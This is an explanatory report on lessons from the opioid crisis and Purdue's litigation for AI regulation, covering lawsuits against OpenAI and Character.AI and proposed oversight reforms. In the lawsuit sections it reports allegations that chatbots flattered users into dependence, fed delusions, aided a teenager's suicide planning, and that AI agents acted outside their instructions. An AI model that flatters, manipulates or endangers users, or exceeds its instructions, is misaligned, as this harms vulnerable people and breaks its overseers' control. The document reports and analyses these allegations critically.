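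Most of the settlement goes to governments to address the opioid crisis. People who became addicted or lost relatives share $865 million, which is less than the $1 billion or more spent on professional fees in the bankruptcy. Individual payments should range from about $8,000 to $16,000. By May 2026 about 40 per cent of the individual claims had failed, and some families no longer have prescription records from two decades ago.

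A new company, Knoa Pharma, has taken over Purdue's manufacturing. It is barred from marketing opioids, and an independent monitor oversees how it supplies them. NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor* describes the company as a nonprofit focused on treating opioid addiction. Disputes over money continue. In October 2026 the bankruptcy judge refused to stop the sale of Richard Sackler's Connecticut mansion, which the family had pledged towards the settlement, and Sackler plans to appeal.

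Purdue and the Sacklers must publish more than 30 million documents through an archive at the University of California, San Francisco, according to *Minnesota to receive $59M more in opioid settlement dollars* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). *Members Of Purdue Public Record Disclosure Board Named* (Cole Schotz) estimates the collection at about 100 million pages. So the fullest account of what Purdue knew will come out more than 30 years after OxyContin's launch.

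### Why cities and states claimed public nuisance

Patients who sued Purdue in the early 2000s usually lost because they could not prove causation. According to Jones, Purdue said that to recover its money, an insurer would have to show that a representative had misled a particular doctor, that the doctor had prescribed OxyContin because of that, and that the insurer had paid more than it would have for another painkiller. In one Texas case the doctor testified that a better warning would not have changed the decision to prescribe.

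A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares, such as the use of a road. By claiming nuisance, a city could argue that a company's conduct had contributed substantially to an epidemic, without linking each tablet to a particular lie. It could use death rates and sales totals as evidence, and a company could not defend itself simply by blaming users. The city could also ask for money to repair the damage, such as the cost of addiction treatment.

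Critics object that nuisance law developed around land and public spaces, where the defendant could stop the harm, whereas a drug company loses control of a tablet once it sells it. They also warn that if selling a lawful product can be a nuisance, judges could end up regulating cars, sugar or alcohol. Courts have split on this, sometimes within the same case.

| Place | Defendants | Trial result | What happened next |
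|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma | Johnson & Johnson | Judge ordered $465 million in 2019 | State supreme court reversed it in 2021 |
| California counties and Oakland | Four manufacturers | Judge ruled for the companies in 2021 | |
| New York | Teva | Jury found a nuisance in 2021 | Teva settled |
| Two Ohio counties | CVS, Walgreens and Walmart | Jury found a nuisance in 2021; judge ordered $650.6 million | State supreme court held in 2024 that Ohio law bars such claims |
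| San Francisco | Walgreens | Judge found a nuisance in 2022 | Walgreens settled |
| Huntington and Cabell County, West Virginia | Three wholesalers | Judge ruled for the companies in 2022 | Appeal court revived the case in 2025 |

Opioid companies have agreed to settlements totaling more than $50 billion, so the theory was far more effective in negotiation than its record in court suggests. Because there were thousands of plaintiffs, even a moderate chance of losing each case threatened a company's survival.

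The objection about control would be weaker against a chatbot company, which runs its product continuously and can change it quickly. But a city would still have to show that private conversations had damaged a right shared by the public, not just harmed many individuals.

### State lawsuits against OpenAI

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the 83-page complaint alleges that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and drove users to suicide. Florida wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable, which would go further than either federal case against Purdue went with the Sacklers.

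Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. They mainly claim that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of using sycophancy and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

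A state can generally prove deception more easily than it can prove that ChatGPT caused a death, because it doesn't have to link a company's misleading statement to a particular tragedy. In this respect, the suits resemble the opioid cases after plaintiffs moved away from claims about individual injuries.

The states cite safety commitments that they say OpenAI did not keep, including a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also cite the company's rating of the app as suitable from the age of 12 or 13, and its admissions about AI agents that acted outside their instructions. They say evidence from whistleblowers shows that OpenAI should have known of the dangers. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

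No court has decided whether any of this is true. The states share lawyers, and large parts of the eight suits are identical, so the suits are not eight separate investigations.

### Families who sued over suicide and delusion

In the best-known private case, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from turning to his family and helped him plan his suicide. They cite his conversations with it and say OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but no one stepped in. OpenAI denies that it caused his death. It says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times, he got around its safeguards, and he had thought about suicide before he used ChatGPT.

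Other suits concern delusions. Allan Brooks, a Canadian with no history of mental illness, alleges that over three weeks of conversation ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a mathematical discovery that endangered the internet. He repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and ChatGPT assured him that it was.

Plaintiffs suing over chatbots have fuller records than OxyContin patients had, because a chatbot leaves a transcript of the whole conversation. Purdue's sales representatives kept notes of their calls on doctors, and in one from 1998, quoted by ProPublica, a salesman wrote that he had "talked of less euphoria". Causation is still hard to prove, because a transcript can show that a chatbot gave a terrible answer but not what the person would have done without it. Plaintiffs can learn what the company knew only from internal documents.

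Bernard and Hendrix count 12 complaints that the organisation Tech Justice Law and its partners filed against OpenAI before October 2026, and four more that month. California's courts have combined many of these cases into a single proceeding. Combining them could bring out internal documents more efficiently, but one secrecy order could cover all of the cases, as has often happened in lawsuits over defective products.

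Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. Citing their messages, she alleged that the company's chatbot had drawn him into an emotional and sexual relationship. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this argument at that stage and allowed most of the claims to continue, including some that treated the app as a defective product. Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so her case ended before a trial could test the evidence.

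The terms of the settlement are private, and no court found that the chatbot caused a death. A family has every right to settle, but as in the early Purdue cases, the public learns less from a settlement than it would have from a trial.

### A lawsuit built on the companies' own warnings

On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices and cite statements by company leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

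The suit is only weeks old and faces several obstacles. Private plaintiffs under that law must normally show that they have already lost money or property, which is difficult when the harm is a future catastrophe. The companies can also argue that a decision this large belongs to Congress. And a warning that AI in general might become catastrophic does not admit that a particular model is dangerous now, whereas Purdue's file on withdrawal concerned 11 identifiable patients and a drug already on sale.

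### What the social media cases have settled

Lawsuits against social media companies have gone further than those against chatbot makers. In March 2026 Meta and YouTube lost a trial over social media addiction, and Stan puts the verdicts against social media companies at $375 million. In August Meta settled with state attorneys general over claims much like those the states now make against OpenAI. Each verdict is a finding only about the facts of its own case, and the settlement may reflect only what Meta would pay to avoid a trial. In April, 2,634 more social media cases were pending in a single federal proceeding, according to Bloomberg Law.

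These cases matter for AI mainly because of Section 230, a 1996 law that protects online services from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs got around it by challenging the design of the apps rather than what users posted. Chatbot makers have a weaker claim to this protection because their own products generate the text, and Stan reports that courts have rejected the defence for chatbots.

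The social media plaintiffs also had internal research. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released documents including a finding that Instagram worsened body-image problems for about a third of the teenage girls who had them. *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (Claims Journal, 2026) argues that a key question for generative AI, as for tobacco, is whether its makers know their product is addictive. No comparable document about chatbot dependence has become public.

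The lawsuits against AI companies are young, and we can conclude little from the absence of damaging documents in public until plaintiffs have been able to search the companies' files. In 2004 the public had also seen few of Purdue's internal documents, because judges had sealed them.

### Are the warnings candour or promotion?

Purdue publicly denied a risk that its staff discussed in private. AI leaders, by contrast, have often publicly described dangers more alarming than anything their critics could prove. In May 2023, Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

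Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI suggest that such warnings are not only promotion, because Altman raised the concern privately before OpenAI existed. In May 2015, he wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and had concluded that it almost certainly could not. He proposed that they build it first. Scientists with no AI product to sell, such as Yoshua Bengio, have given similar warnings.

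A sincere warning can still be good for business. Telling investors that a technology could transform or destroy the world also tells them that it is powerful. The belief that someone will build it anyway is also convenient, because it makes the danger a reason to build faster instead of stopping. Altman expressed his fear and set out a plan for a company in the same email, so there may be no way to say which was the real motive.

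The same lawsuit revealed that OpenAI's public and private statements also differed on openness. When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish. Within weeks Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, wrote to colleagues that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building advanced AI. There were safety arguments for this, but OpenAI gave the public the more attractive version.

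Companies that are open about distant dangers may not be as open about their products' present harms, because the legal risks differ. A prediction of extinction identifies no victim and is hard to use in a claim for damages, but plaintiffs can cite a company's admission that its chatbot is harming some users in a complaint filed within weeks. OpenAI published its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning in October 2025, two months after the Raines sued. It may have been working on them already, but families had no such figures when deciding whether to let their children use ChatGPT.

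AI companies' record is still much better than Purdue's. OpenAI publicly described its sycophantic update within days, and developers regularly publish unfavourable test results. There is no public evidence that an AI company has measured a serious harm to users, decided not to write it up and continued to advertise the opposite. If a company has done this, the public will probably learn of it through a court case or an employee.

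### What employees can safely say

AI companies have at times made it costly for employees to speak out. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also barred signatories from mentioning that the agreements existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth.

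Altman said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. OpenAI said it had never used that power, and it released former employees from the agreements. In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's contracts had also discouraged staff from going to the authorities. OpenAI replied that its policies protected their right to do so.

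These agreements could have concealed risks much as Purdue's settlements did, by requiring people to stay silent to get money they were owed or badly wanted. The agreements failed sooner, partly because AI researchers can easily find other jobs and some were willing to give up large sums.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies to stop punishing people who criticize them over risks and to set up anonymous ways to report those risks. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers they worried about involved no illegal act.

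California's SB 53 fills part of this gap. It protects employees responsible for assessing or managing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people within the company. But the law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. An employee who found that a chatbot was leaving thousands of lonely users worse off, one at a time, would have to rely on older laws, which generally protect only employees who reasonably believe the company has broken the law.

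## Which opioid reforms worked and which could apply to AI

Lawsuits and whistleblowers usually reveal a danger after it has hurt people. Since 2007, Congress, the states and the FDA have introduced reforms meant to work sooner, and most have counterparts in proposals for AI. The effects of the opioid reforms are hard to separate because several began within a few years of one another and opioid prescribing was already falling after 2012.

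### A public register of payments to doctors

A 2010 federal law requires drug companies to report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals, and the government publishes payments from August 2013 onwards in a searchable register. The register has been most useful to researchers, and much of the evidence linking company payments to opioid prescribing depends on it.

There is less reason to think that the disclosure law restrained the companies. It doesn't forbid payments, and Purdue went on paying doctors to promote OxyContin after 2013. The law's register also would not have shown the nearly $9 million that five opioid makers gave to patient groups and medical societies, or Purdue's payment to Practice Fusion for recommending opioids through its software. Senate investigators and prosecutors uncovered those payments.

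The closest proposal for AI is to disclose what developers give the people who evaluate their models. Disclosure would cost little and wouldn't require prior agreement on what makes a model safe. It would have revealed OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath from the start. But an AI register would need to cover more than money, because evaluators such as METR also depend on developers for access and free tokens. METR discloses this voluntarily, but a less scrupulous evaluator might not.

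### Courses that doctors could ignore

In 2007, after the painkiller Vioxx was linked to many deaths from heart attacks and strokes, Congress let the FDA require risk-management programmes for dangerous drugs. In 2012 the agency approved one for OxyContin and other long-acting opioids. Its main component was voluntary training for doctors in safe prescribing. Manufacturers paid for the courses, and accredited education organisations designed them around messages from the FDA.

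The programme aimed to have trained 80,000 prescribers after two years, 160,000 after three and 192,000 after four. The HHS Office of Inspector General, the federal health department's watchdog, found in *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) that the manufacturers repeatedly missed these targets. The FDA could not tell whether the programme had reduced addiction, overdoses or deaths, because it had no baseline figures and could not separate the programme's effects from those of other reforms. The same office had pointed out in *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* (2013) that the FDA could ask companies for specific data on whether such programmes worked but could not require it.

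The FDA also contributed to the failure. It often reviewed reports so late that the companies had no time to respond before the next ones were due. In 2018 it stopped trying to judge the programme by its effect on patients and began judging it by how many prescribers took the training, which is easier to count. But doctors can complete the training without changing how they prescribe.

A stricter programme for fast-acting fentanyl products did somewhat better. These drugs are 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine and approved only for cancer patients whose bodies are already used to opioids. Prescribers and pharmacies had to train and enrol, and patients had to sign an agreement about the risks. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, a study of older Americans on Medicare, found a lasting fall in the share of these drugs that went to patients without known opioid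 tolerance, but only a temporary fall in overall prescribing. Nobody compared the two programmes directly, but it makes sense that requirements for supplying a drug would change more prescriptions than an optional course.

In June 2018 Canada's health minister asked 103 companies and organisations to stop marketing opioids to health professionals. Eisenkraft Klein, Lexchin and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmaceutical company responses to Canadian opioid advertising restrictions*, found that only 41 replied. Many denied marketing opioids, and others described what they did as "education" or "information". Purdue said it would continue to support accredited courses and answer doctors' questions. A year later the regulator restricted advertising for certain opioids to statements it had already authorised in the official product information. Voluntary promises by AI companies have the same weakness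 if the companies define the terms themselves.

Incident reporting is the AI proposal closest to these programmes. Drug makers must report side effects that appear after approval. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, wants the same duty for AI developers (*We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*). California already requires large developers to report the most serious incidents, but its definition of these would normally exclude the case of a user whose delusions worsen over three weeks of conversation.

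Incident reports on everyday harm would suit AI well, because developers can search their own records for it. The FDA's experience suggests that the law would also need to make someone read the reports by a deadline and give them the power to demand missing data. Companies would also have to report how many people use the product, because 500 reports of self-harm among a million users is a much higher rate than 500 among a billion.

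### Studies that arrived 29 years after approval

The 2007 law also let the FDA order companies to study a drug already on sale. In 2013 it ordered the makers of long-acting opioids to measure how often long-term patients became addicted or overdosed. *Regulatory Background and the Evolving Opioid Landscape* (McAninch, 2025) reports that the companies formed a consortium and that the FDA replaced its five original orders with eleven in 2016. Several of these were for preparatory work, such as testing whether a questionnaire could identify misuse in people with chronic pain. The main results were presented to FDA advisers at a public meeting in May 2025.

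One of the two main studies followed patients for a year after they began long-term treatment. The FDA (2025) published these results:

| New cases within 12 months | Patients starting long-acting opioids | Patients starting any strong opioid on most days |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse (taking the drug for pain, but not as prescribed) | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Abuse (taking it for another effect) | 9.4% | 8.6% |
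| Moderate or severe opioid use disorder, standard criteria | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| The same disorder, criteria adjusted for pain | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The adjusted criteria counted most symptoms only if the patient gave a reason other than pain. The choice of criteria changes the estimate by a factor of two to four, so the old argument over pseudoaddiction is not entirely settled. But even the lowest figure, 1.4 per cent in one year, is about 40 times the fraction in Porter and Jick's letter. The study excluded people with a recent diagnosis of opioid use disorder, and its volunteers may have differed from other patients.

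The other study used the records of 220,249 patients who began long-term treatment between 2006 and 2016. Depending on the insurer, about 1.5 to 4 per cent had an opioid overdose within five years, and about 17 per cent of first overdoses were fatal. Some of these overdoses may have involved heroin or fentanyl rather than the prescribed drug. About 80 per cent of the patients dropped out of the records before five years had passed, so the estimates could be too high or too low.

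Neither study tested whether long-term opioids work. The FDA has also ordered a randomised trial, which is still outstanding. Pink Sheet's *Opioid Long-Term Effectiveness* reports that FDA advisers who reviewed a proposed design thought the trial could recruit patients but that its outcome was foreseeable.

Required studies worked in that they produced much better evidence than Purdue ever had. They also show that companies can fund research that reflects badly on their products if a regulator approves the methods in advance. But the orders came 17 years after OxyContin's launch, and the companies took another 12 years to fulfil them. They had little reason to hurry because they could keep selling their drugs throughout.

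The AI equivalent would be independent testing paid for through a neutral body. Developers would contribute to a fund, and the body would choose the evaluators, approve the methods and publish the results. Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better than its own payments to Accenture. The arrangement would stop a developer from dropping an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, provided the law also gave evaluators access to the models.

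Speed is the harder problem, because a developer might replace its models dozens of times in 12 years. A fund should use long studies for questions that will still matter after a model is replaced, such as whether months of conversation with a companion chatbot make people lonelier, and test each new model quickly before release. Missed deadlines would also need consequences, such as a ban on new versions until the late study is delivered.

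### New words on the label

In July 2025 the FDA used these findings to change the labels of all opioid painkillers. Companies must add the estimates of addiction and overdose, and warn more strongly about high doses. They must also remove the phrase "extended treatment period", which readers could take to mean that good evidence supported long treatment. OxyContin's label had contained similar wording since 2001. In its announcement, the FDA acknowledged that it had approved OxyContin without data on long-term use in many of the patient groups that later received it.

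It's too early to expect evidence on whether the new labels change prescribing. Pink Sheet's *Where Is OxyContin Abuse Deterrent Data?* reports that the FDA's advisers disagreed about adding the numbers because some doubted that the numbers applied to patients in general. The consumer group Public Citizen, which petitioned for stricter labels in 2012, complains that the new information goes deep inside a long document instead of in the boxed warning. Its newsletter also reported that companies had not finished making the changes (Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA* (2026)).

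AI developers could copy the best part of this reform immediately by stating, next to each safety claim, what they have not tested. A companion app might have to say that nobody has studied its effects beyond a month. Unlike a printed leaflet, the statement could appear in the product itself. But doctors are trained to read drug labels and can act on them for their patients, while most chatbot users have nobody to do this for them.

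### Prescription monitoring

Nearly every state now has an electronic successor to the triplicate form, a database in which pharmacies record each prescription for a controlled drug. Doctors can check it to see whether a patient is already getting opioids elsewhere. A research brief from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls these databases the states' primary tool for controlling the supply of prescription opioids, but says the evidence for supply controls in general is mixed. Half of federal drug control money for 2020, $17 billion, went to reducing supply, compared with $15 billion for treatment and $2 billion for prevention.

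Some studies have found more heroin deaths in states with prescription monitoring, while others found no link, according to *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids*. States with worsening drug problems may be quicker to adopt monitoring, which would produce such a link even if monitoring did no harm. But a doctor who discovers that a patient is visiting several clinics can offer treatment or refuse to prescribe, and a patient who is refused may look for heroin.

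Giving researchers access to chatbot usage data is the AI proposal closest to a prescription database, though chatbot records are far more detailed and far more private. To protect privacy, the company could run outside researchers' questions under supervision, using automated classifiers like those in OpenAI and MIT's study of ChatGPT. The researchers would receive only totals. Regular figures would also meet Steven Adler's demand that OpenAI prove its claims about mental health.

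The system's purpose would have to stay narrow. If companies or the police used it to identify troubled people and cut off their access, some would move to apps that keep no records or to models run on their own computers. Researchers would then no longer be able to observe the users they most needed to study.

### The tablet that was harder to crush

The best-known technical fix of the opioid crisis was Purdue's new OxyContin tablet, which was harder to crush, break or dissolve and formed a thick gel that was difficult to inject. The FDA approved it in April 2010 (FDA, 2013), and Purdue stopped shipping the original to pharmacies that August. People could still misuse the new tablet, most simply by swallowing more of it.

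The maker of Talwin, another opioid painkiller, had already tried to deter abuse in 1982 by adding naloxone to the tablets so that people who injected them got no high. Misuse fell sharply, though cheaper heroin may explain part of the fall. In *Purdue’s development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition*, DiMario, Knight and colleagues (2026) draw on more than 80 internal documents to conclude that Purdue took up the idea mainly because of concern about competition.

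In September 2000 the drug company Endo applied to sell a generic version of OxyContin, and Purdue sued it for patent infringement. In January 2004 a federal judge ruled that Purdue could not enforce the patents because it had misled the patent office. OxyContin made up about 80 per cent of Purdue's sales. The month after the ruling, Purdue's consultants at McKinsey advised it to cut most of its drug research, but they were cautiously optimistic about an "abuse-resistant" OxyContin and estimated that its American sales could peak at $2.9 billion.

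Purdue also began negotiating with Grünenthal, a German company that owned suitable technology. Grünenthal thought the new tablet could extend OxyContin's exclusivity by about ten years. But in January 2005 a McKinsey consultant pointed out that a patent on the new tablet would not stop competitors from copying the old one unless the FDA required every oxycodone product to resist abuse.

An appeals court ruled for Purdue in February 2006, and Endo agreed to stop selling its generic by the end of the year. With the threat gone, Purdue slowed its work on the new tablet, then returned to it as the FDA became stricter about opioid risks. In April 2013, the FDA decided that the original tablet's benefits no longer outweighed its risks and refused to approve generic copies, which gave Purdue much of what the consultant had said it would need.

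The company's motive does not make the FDA's decision wrong. If two tablets relieve pain equally well and one is easier to inject, there is good reason to keep copies of the easier one off the market. DiMario and colleagues acknowledge that the archive is incomplete and that documents cannot prove what caused a decision. McKinsey had projected a launch in 2009, so the slowdown after 2006 may have delayed the new version by only about a year. Still, people were crushing the tablets the whole time. In Canada, Purdue did not introduce the new version until 2012, when its patents there expired.

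### Did the new tablet save lives?

*Reframing the Overdose Crisis*, an article on Canadian policy, reports that the reformulation reduced injecting and snorting of OxyContin, and that studies linked it to fewer calls to poison centres and fewer overdose deaths involving slow-release oxycodone. But the drugs people took instead were a problem.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2019), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, found that opioid consumption stopped rising in August 2010 and that heroin deaths began to climb the following month, more steeply where heroin and prescription opioids had been easier to get beforehand. They estimate that each opioid death the reformulated tablet prevented was replaced by a heroin death, so it saved no lives overall. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states and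 found that heroin deaths rose most where OxyContin misuse had been most common. A survey of people entering treatment, summarised in *2013 Update in addiction medicine for the generalist*, also found fewer using the long-acting tablets and more using heroin after the reformulation.

Other research has found that people were already moving from prescription opioids to heroin before 2010, but the reformulation could still have made things worse. A national trend toward heroin would not by itself explain why deaths rose fastest in the states with the most OxyContin misuse, though those states may have been vulnerable in other ways. The tablet's share of the whole heroin epidemic is much less certain. In their published paper, Alpert, Powell and Pacula attribute the epidemic "largely" to the reformulation, while in their earlier working paper they attributed a substantial share of the increase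 to it.

These studies also don't settle the long-term effect. *Dynamics of combatting market-driven epidemics* suggests that falling prescriptions after 2011 may have prevented some new addictions, even as many people who were already addicted switched to illegal drugs. Existing users were harmed first, and they needed addiction treatment to be available before the old tablet disappeared.

A manufacturer will prefer a safety fix that keeps its product on sale. Purdue's new OxyContin tablet addressed crushing, which the company could blame on drug abusers, but it did nothing about doctors who prescribed the drug for years for back pain. A chatbot company could similarly add a reminder to take a break while keeping the flattery that makes people want to stay. Outsiders should judge such a fix by its effect on total harm, including harm to people who switch to something else. Regulators should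 also be careful about requiring one company's safeguard, because the rule may protect that company from cheaper competitors even if it doesn't protect the public.

### Patients whose doctors cut their doses

In 2016 the CDC advised family doctors to avoid raising a patient's daily dose to the equivalent of 90 milligrams of morphine or more, or to carefully justify doing so. The guideline was voluntary, and it did not tell doctors to force existing patients below that level. McAninch, an FDA official, says some guidelines were still misapplied as hard limits, and that doctors abruptly cut patients' doses, stopped their opioids or dismissed them from their practices.

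Most patients who take opioids long-term are physically dependent on them, and the FDA reports that rapid dose cuts have led to serious withdrawal symptoms, uncontrolled pain and suicide. These reports establish that rapid cuts can cause harm but not how often they do, and the two studies the FDA required were not designed to measure that. The frequency is hard to estimate because doctors may be more likely to cut the doses of patients who are already doing badly.

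In 2019 the FDA added advice to opioid labels on reducing doses gradually and to suit each patient, and the 2025 label changes repeat it. In 2022 the CDC revised its guideline, removing the fixed dose number from its main recommendations and warning against using them as rigid rules. Both corrections were sensible, but they came three and six years after the CDC's original 2016 advice.

Some users become attached to chatbots, and those in distress may be the most attached, though nothing suggests that losing a chatbot is as dangerous as opioid withdrawal. Before removing a companion chatbot or changing its personality, a company could give notice, make the change gradually and direct users to human help. Regulators should also expect others to treat any number in their guidance as a strict limit. If they recommended no more than an hour a day with a companion app, a school or insurer might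 cut everyone off after an hour, including people the app was helping.

### Would premarket approval work for AI?

The bill that Congress may pass early in 2027 would require premarket approval for the most powerful AI models. Javorsky's best example of the value of premarket approval is thalidomide, a sleeping pill that was already on sale in dozens of countries when its application reached Frances Kelsey, a new FDA reviewer, in 1960. Kelsey refused to approve it because the company had not shown that it was safe, and she kept refusing despite dozens of visits from the company. Thalidomide went on to cause severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States.

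Requiring approval also produces information, because a company that cannot sell without permission has a strong reason to answer the regulator's questions. In a 2024 study of what AI policy could learn from the FDA, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, pointed out that drug makers must submit large amounts of internal documentation. The FDA then does its own analysis, which sometimes contradicts the manufacturer's.

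The same study explains that AI is a harder case because makers of general-purpose models seldom make claims specific enough to test, whereas the FDA can ask whether a drug works for a stated purpose. One chatbot may write code, explain a diagnosis and comfort someone who is grieving. A regulator could instead approve particular uses, such as companionship for teenagers, or check every powerful model for a short list of catastrophic dangers. But a company could avoid review of a particular use by never calling its chatbot a companion, so the rule would have to depend on how people actually used it.

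Models also change too often for a full review each time, but OpenAI's sycophantic update shows that a developer can't assume a change is harmless. A regulator might be able to approve the developer's procedure for testing small changes and require a new review for large ones.

The law would also have to define which models it covers, and such definitions quickly become outdated. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, cites a projection that the cost of training a model at SB 1047's computing threshold would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029. Because the bill also required a training cost of $100 million, it would have stopped covering equally large models once they became cheaper to train. The state could have updated the computing threshold but not the cost threshold. Letting an agency update both would solve this, but it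 would also give companies a reason to lobby the agency every year.

Requiring approval before release would be most valuable for open models, whose weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) are published, but it would also be hardest to enforce for them. A company that runs its own chatbot can withdraw a bad version within days, as OpenAI did. Once weights are published, anyone can keep a copy and remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall those copies. An American agency could stop an American company from publishing dangerous weights, but not a foreign one. Javorsky thinks open models would be nearly impossible to regulate, but notes that only a handful of companies can afford to build the most advanced systems.

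Cautious regulation also has drawbacks. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of research fell roughly eightyfold after adjusting for inflation. Javorsky attributes part of this to regulators, who get blamed for approving a bad drug but rarely for delaying a good one. Regulation can't account for the whole decline, because scientists had already found many of the easier drugs. But small companies struggle to pay for drug approval, and a similar system for AI could leave the market to the largest developers.

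Companies could also capture the agency. OxyContin went through premarket approval, and its approved label gave Purdue's sales representatives a sentence to quote. An AI company could advertise its approval in the same way. Both drug cases depended heavily on one reviewer. Kelsey resisted pressure to approve thalidomide, while Curtis Wright sided with Purdue against some of his colleagues. An AI regulator could reduce that dependence by assigning more than one reviewer to each model and publishing their disagreements when it approves the model. If the FDA had done this in 1995, doctors could have read that one of its toxicologists had asked for tests on crushed tablets and that Purdue had refused.
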